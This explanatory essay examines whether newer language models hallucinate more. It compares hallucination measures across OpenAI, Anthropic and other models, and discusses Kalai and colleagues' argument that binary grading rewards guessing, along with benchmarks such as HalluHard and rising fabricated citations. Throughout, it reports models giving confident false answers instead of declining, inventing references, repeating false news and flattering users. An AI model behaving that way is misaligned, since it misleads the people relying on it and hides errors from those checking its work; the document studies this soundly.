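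The 80% horizon is far shorter in real work at AI companies than benchmarks suggest. Naam estimates it at about nine minutes at Google and, after allowing for unclear instructions and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Projections from benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Even if the newcomers whom METR timed take ten times as long as an expert, correcting for this would leave the projections three to four times as long as Naam's estimates.

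The same data contradict the idea that errors simply add up. If an agent completed 80% of 16-minute tasks and had a constant risk of failure per minute, it would complete half of 50-minute tasks, 3.5% of four-hour tasks and 0.1% of eight-hour tasks. Yet OpenAI's agents completed 35% of tasks of four to eight hours without help in October. Researchers may hand over long tasks only when they expect success, which would raise that rate, but it is hard to explain a tenfold difference this way alone. Many of the failures on short tasks must come from something other than length.

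The other 65% of those long tasks still needed human help or failed. TechRadar reported in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* that success from August to October ranged from 69% on communication to 43% on building research infrastructure. Work that looked finished could also contain mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct. An agent can't fix an error it doesn't notice, and any later work that relies on that error will also be wrong.

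People currently stop much of this build-up. OpenAI said in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but only under human direction. Suppose a long project has four parts, and an agent completes each part in 46% of attempts, OpenAI's rate for tasks of two to four hours. If nobody checks the parts, and success on each is independent of the others, all four come out right 4.5% of the time. If a researcher checks each part and has the agent redo it until it is right, the project takes about nine attempts on average, and the researcher has to check each one.

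## Whether newer models hallucinate more

People can stop an agent's mistakes from building up only if they notice them, and a false statement in fluent, confident prose is easy to miss. Many people believe that newer models hallucinate more than older ones, meaning that they present more false or unsupported statements as fact. If so, models have become less reliable about facts while their scores in mathematics and programming have risen.

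### One table from April 2025

The belief that newer models hallucinate more comes largely from OpenAI's (2025) system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model's tests and risks. In this one, OpenAI reported results on two sets of short factual questions. SimpleQA has about 4,000 questions on many subjects, and PersonQA, an internal test, has questions about people.

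| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

The smaller o4-mini did worst, which OpenAI had expected because small models know less. More surprisingly, o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA was twice that of o1, its less capable predecessor. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, both right and wrong, but said the cause needed more research.

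OpenAI did not define its rates exactly. If they are shares of all questions, o1 gave no answer to 37% of PersonQA questions and o3 gave none to 8%. On that reading, out of every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. Of the answers o3 gave, 36% were wrong, compared with 25% for o1. This would happen if o3 did as well as o1 on the questions that o1 answered and guessed on most of the others, getting about 41% of those guesses right.

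Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA, and he was not sure that the result deserved dozens of headlines. According to TechRider.ro's *Halucinațiile AI devin din ce în ce mai grave*, New Scientist reported in May 2025 that hallucinations seemed to be getting worse. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that hallucinations were not necessarily more common in reasoning models.

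### What a hallucination rate can measure

People use "hallucination rate" for several different quantities. Three of them apply to short questions, where each answer is right or wrong and the model may also decline to answer (abstention):

- Wrong answers as a share of all questions.
- Wrong answers as a share of the answers given, which leaves out the questions that the model declined.
- Wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not get right. This measures how often a model that lacks the answer gives a false one instead of declining.

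Long answers contain many claims, so researchers measure the share that no source supports. When a model summarises a document, they count the statements that the document does not support, even if those statements are true. A summary that corrects a mistake in the document would therefore score worse.

These rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose an older model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, while a newer one answers 80 correctly, gets 16 wrong and declines 4.

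| Wrong answers as a share of | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 30% | 16% |
| Answers given | 43% | 17% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 50% | 80% |

The newer model gives about half as many false answers as the older one. But when it doesn't answer correctly, it is much more likely than the older model to give a false answer instead of declining.

### How GPT-5.5 got a rate of 86%

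Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the third measure. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. It is a test of what models know without looking anything up. The company reports accuracy, which is the share of all questions answered correctly, and two other numbers:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

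index = percentage right − percentage wrong

In April 2026 Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*, listed GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model, and an index of 20. This means that 37% of its answers were wrong (57 − 20), and the remaining 6% were partly right or missing. Its hallucination rate was 86%, which is the 37% that were wrong divided by the 43% that were not fully right. That rate is more than twice the share of all its answers that were false.

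Claude Opus 4.1 led in November 2025, with an index of 4.8 and a hallucination rate of 48%. Its other figures can be calculated from these two. The table does not count partly right answers as answers given.

| | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36% | 57% |
| Wrong | 31% | 37% |
| Partly right or no answer | 33% | 6% |
| Wrong among answers given | 46% | 39% |
| Hallucination rate | 48% | 86% |

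GPT-5.5 gave more wrong answers than Claude Opus 4.1 and declined to answer much less often, but a larger share of its answers was right. Comparing OpenAI's models with each other is fairer, because these two models come from different companies and Anthropic's have tended to decline more often. GPT-5's hallucination rate in November was already around 80% or more, since it was more than three times that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which Artificial Analysis put at 26% in one place and 28% in another. Only three models then had an index above zero, and GPT-5 was not one of them. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, OpenAI's models gained a lot of knowledge but still rarely declined to answer.

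Other models did better at this. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest index in April, at 33. No model got more than 57% of the questions right, so Gemini was wrong on at most 24%. One version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. But its index was no higher than GPT-5.5's, so it got at most about 32% of the questions right and must have left more than half without a full answer.

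The April page describes the same number of questions and the same scoring as the launch announcement, so the two sets of results should be comparable unless the company changed individual questions in between. The highest index score rose from about 5 to 33 in those five months. The best evidence for the view that models have become more inclined to bluff is that Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, had a hallucination rate of 51% in the November test, lower than those of many models released a year later.

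### Why pretraining produces false facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why a model would make false statements even if its training text contained no errors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Nothing about a person predicts their birthday, so a model can only learn it from a text that mentions it.

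Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen exactly once, here 20%, to estimate the chance that the next item will be new. If users ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. A model trained only to imitate text will usually produce a date anyway, because a date normally follows in such a sentence. With 365 possible dates, its answer will almost always be wrong.

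Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on a pretrained model's error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99% under their assumptions:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, w is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities differ from how often things are true. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and the model is perfectly calibrated, the limit is about 18%.

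Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with systematically wrong probabilities could lower its loss by adjusting them. Some false answers are therefore a normal result of good pretraining. A larger training set repeats some facts that previously appeared only once, but it also adds new facts that appear only once, so it does not necessarily remove the problem.

The proof applies to a model straight after pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that used a calculator and a list of known answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful.

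Models also give false answers to questions that don't depend on rare facts. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", partly because it receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. The reasoning model R1 spelt the word out first and counted reliably. Longer reasoning can fix mistakes of this kind, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as a stranger's birthday.

### Why grading rewards guessing

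Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer whenever it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored every answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right can raise a model's score but never lower it.

They propose adding an instruction to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than a fraction t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a right one earns one point and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that is right with probability p can then expect this score from answering:

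expected score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The result is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3.

Imagine a test of 100 questions. A model is certain of 50 answers, 60% confident of another 30 and 10% confident of the last 20, and its confidence is accurate. If it answers everything, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong. If it skips the last 20, it gets 68 right and 12 wrong. If it answers only when certain, it gets 50 right and none wrong.

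| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer everything | Skip the last 20 | Answer only when certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **70** | 68 | 50 |
| 1 | 40 | **56** | 50 |
| 3 | −20 | 32 | **50** |
| 9 | −200 | −40 | **50** |

The model's knowledge is the same in every cell of the table. With no penalty, the best policy produces 30 false answers. With a penalty of one point, the best policy produces 12 false answers and only two fewer right ones.

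The same arithmetic changes the comparison that started the debate. On PersonQA, o3 scores 59 and o1 scores 47 by accuracy alone. If each wrong answer loses a point, and OpenAI's rates are shares of all questions, o1 scores 31 and o3 scores 26. The order changes because guesses that are right 41% of the time raise accuracy but lower a score that subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

Kalai and colleagues are probably right that grading encourages guessing, but grading cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's models faced the same public benchmarks as OpenAI's, yet Claude Haiku 4.5 was far more likely to decline to answer than GPT-5. Developers also decide what to reward in training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so the paper's emphasis on other people's tests is convenient for their employer. The incentives have since changed a little, because Artificial Analysis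 includes AA-Omniscience, which deducts points for wrong guesses, in its general ranking of models.

### Long answers with citations

Most people ask models for more than a date or a name. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations, using 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another model wrote the follow-up questions, and each conversation lasted three turns. In the first three subjects, the tested model had to cite sources for its claims. Software then took up to five claims from each answer, fetched the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked whether each source existed and supported the claim. For programming, an automatic judge looked for invented packages, functions and installation commands, and failed the whole answer if it found one.

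| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | |
| GPT-5, thinking | 64.8% | |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The fall from 71.8% to 53.8% within the GPT-5 family reflects both a newer model and longer reasoning. The newer model lowered the hallucination rate by 13 points without thinking and 11 points with it, and thinking lowered it by 5 to 7 points. From o1 to o3, by contrast, hallucination on PersonQA rose.

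More thinking did not reliably reduce hallucination further. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no thinking, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Models that reason for longer tend to write longer answers with more claims and sources, so they have more chances to get something wrong. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

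These rates are high partly because Fan and colleagues chose subjects with many little-known facts and counted a true claim as a hallucination if the cited source did not support it. The automatic judge also disagreed with human checkers about 12% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. These issues should not matter much when comparing two models on the same questions, but the rates do not mean that GPT-5.2 is wrong about half of what it tells an ordinary user.

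Search helped most with sources that do not exist. On the research questions, it reduced Claude Opus 4.5's faulty references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and claims that the source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but unsupported claims fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. A reader who checks only that a cited paper exists will therefore miss most of the remaining errors. Search did not help GPT-5.2 on legal questions, where the rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

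In the subjects with citations, rates also rose from turn to turn, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, rates fell, probably because the later questions were narrower.

A smaller experiment fits Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing. Fan and colleagues asked models about made-up artworks and papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models often declined to answer about the made-up ones but tended to give false answers about the obscure ones. An obscure painting, unlike a made-up one, has left a slight trace in the training text, which may be enough to make a guess worthwhile.

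The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* notes that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, has claimed that language models no longer hallucinate. Even the lowest hallucination rate in HalluHard, about 30%, contradicts his claim, at least for the models of early 2026.

### Supplied documents and false news

The evidence on faithfulness to supplied material is less clear. Vectara, a company, ranks models by how closely their summaries stick to a document. TechRider.ro reported in 2025 that several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, had hallucination rates at least ten points higher than their predecessors. But Forrest Sheng Bao, a researcher at Vectara, found almost no difference in hallucination rates between reasoning models and other models from OpenAI and Google. That suggests the higher rates come from how some developers trained their models rather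 than from reasoning itself.

*HalluWorld* (2026) checks models' statements against small artificial worlds in which the truth is known. Its results on the hardest grid worlds show no visible gain from a year of development. The older o3 had an average hallucination rate of 15.5%, compared with 17.1% for GPT-5.5 and 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. These differences are small, and the average covers only 12 settings, picked because at least five models had done badly on them.

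Models can also repeat falsehoods that somebody else invented. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asks chatbots about false claims in the news. In August 2025 the ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in 35% of cases, about twice as often as a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Over the same year, developers added web search, and the share of questions that the chatbots declined fell from 31% to zero.

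If every reply either repeated the claim, corrected it or declined, the share of corrections must also have risen, from roughly half to 65%. This looks very much like the change from o1 to o3, in which the newer model also answered more questions and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The chatbots differed widely in how often they repeated false claims, from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them. NewsGuard's result concerns the chatbots of 2025 and the quality of what they found online, which a better-informed model would not automatically fix.

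### Fifty published flaws, tested again

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford project, tested whether well-known flaws survive in newer models. Queen and Zou repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results by release date and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of September 2026. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

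By that standard, 22 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, 8 (16%) had persisted and 3 (6%) had strengthened. The three that strengthened are that models prefer their own writing when acting as judges, praise what the user likes, and generate poor random numbers. None of these is a hallucination in the usual sense, although a model that praises whatever the user likes is also a poor source of information.

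The finding that models invent references had expired. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. The findings that models invent names of software packages and make false claims about specialised subjects had weakened but not expired. These results agree with HalluHard, where models with search mostly cited real sources but often misreported their contents.

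The retest has weaknesses. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, notes that the two researchers put it online without peer review, and that some of the results would probably have been out of date after months of review. The expired label describes the trend across models, so a flaw labelled expired can still be strong in a particular model. Developers may also have trained on these famous prompts, which would fix the published example more thoroughly than the underlying fault. Researchers tend to publish striking results, so some effects would probably shrink in any repetition, though a fall from 55% to almost nothing is hard to explain this way.

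### More invented citations from better models

Lawyers keep filing court documents that cite cases that never existed, and researchers keep publishing papers with references to imaginary studies. Such incidents can multiply while models get better, because their number depends on people as well as models:

invented citations that get through = citations taken from models × share invented × share that nobody catches

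The number of false citations reaching the courts can rise even as models become more reliable. Suppose lawyers take 10,000 citations a month from chatbots, half are invented, and the lawyers overlook 2% of the invented ones. Then 100 false citations reach the courts each month. A few years later, lawyers take 500,000 a month and only 5% are invented, but the lawyers have grown used to good answers and overlook 4% of the invented ones. Now 1,000 reach the courts each month, ten times as many as before, although the models invent citations a tenth as often. The count of known cases may rise faster still, because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for false citations.

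Medical journals provide better figures than the courts. A team led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University checked 97.1 million references in 2.47 million biomedical papers, and treated a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four large databases. The fabrication rate was about 4 per 10,000 papers throughout 2023, 51.3 by the end of 2025 and 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. A separate study of half a million papers, described in Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln*, also found a rising share.

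Papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so those published in early 2026 were mostly submitted in the summer and autumn of 2025 and can't show how the models of late 2026 behave. The audit also measures fabricated references per published paper, a rate that would rise with wider use of language models even if every model stayed the same. Topaz's team could not rule out other causes, such as companies that mass-produce fake papers. Commenting on the Stanford retest, Topaz attributed the increase to wider use of language models, including older ones, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*.

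His own experience shows how easily people miss them. He had been studying AI for 15 years when an AI program he was using to polish a paper added a false reference, which passed several rounds of review before an editor caught it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

### The answer for each measure

| Measure | Newer models compared with older ones |
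|---|---|
| Wrong among answers given | Worse from o1 to o3, but the best models improved from late 2025 to spring 2026 |
| Wrong among all questions | Mixed, because some newer models decline much less |
| Wrong answers where the model lacks the right one | Still very high for OpenAI's models in April 2026, much lower for some others |
| Unsupported claims in long answers | Fewer from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, but still common |
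| Departures from supplied material | No clear trend |
| Invented references | Much rarer |
| Repeating false news claims | Worse from 2024 to 2025 |

Which measure matters depends on how people use the model. A person who acts on answers without checking them needs few of the model's answers to be wrong. An automatic system that can pass hard cases to a human needs a model that declines when it lacks the answer. GPT-5.5 did this poorly, although it answered more questions correctly than any other model in the test. Developers can change how readily a model declines without adding to its knowledge, so a high rate of guessing is weak evidence that they have run out of ways to improve their models.
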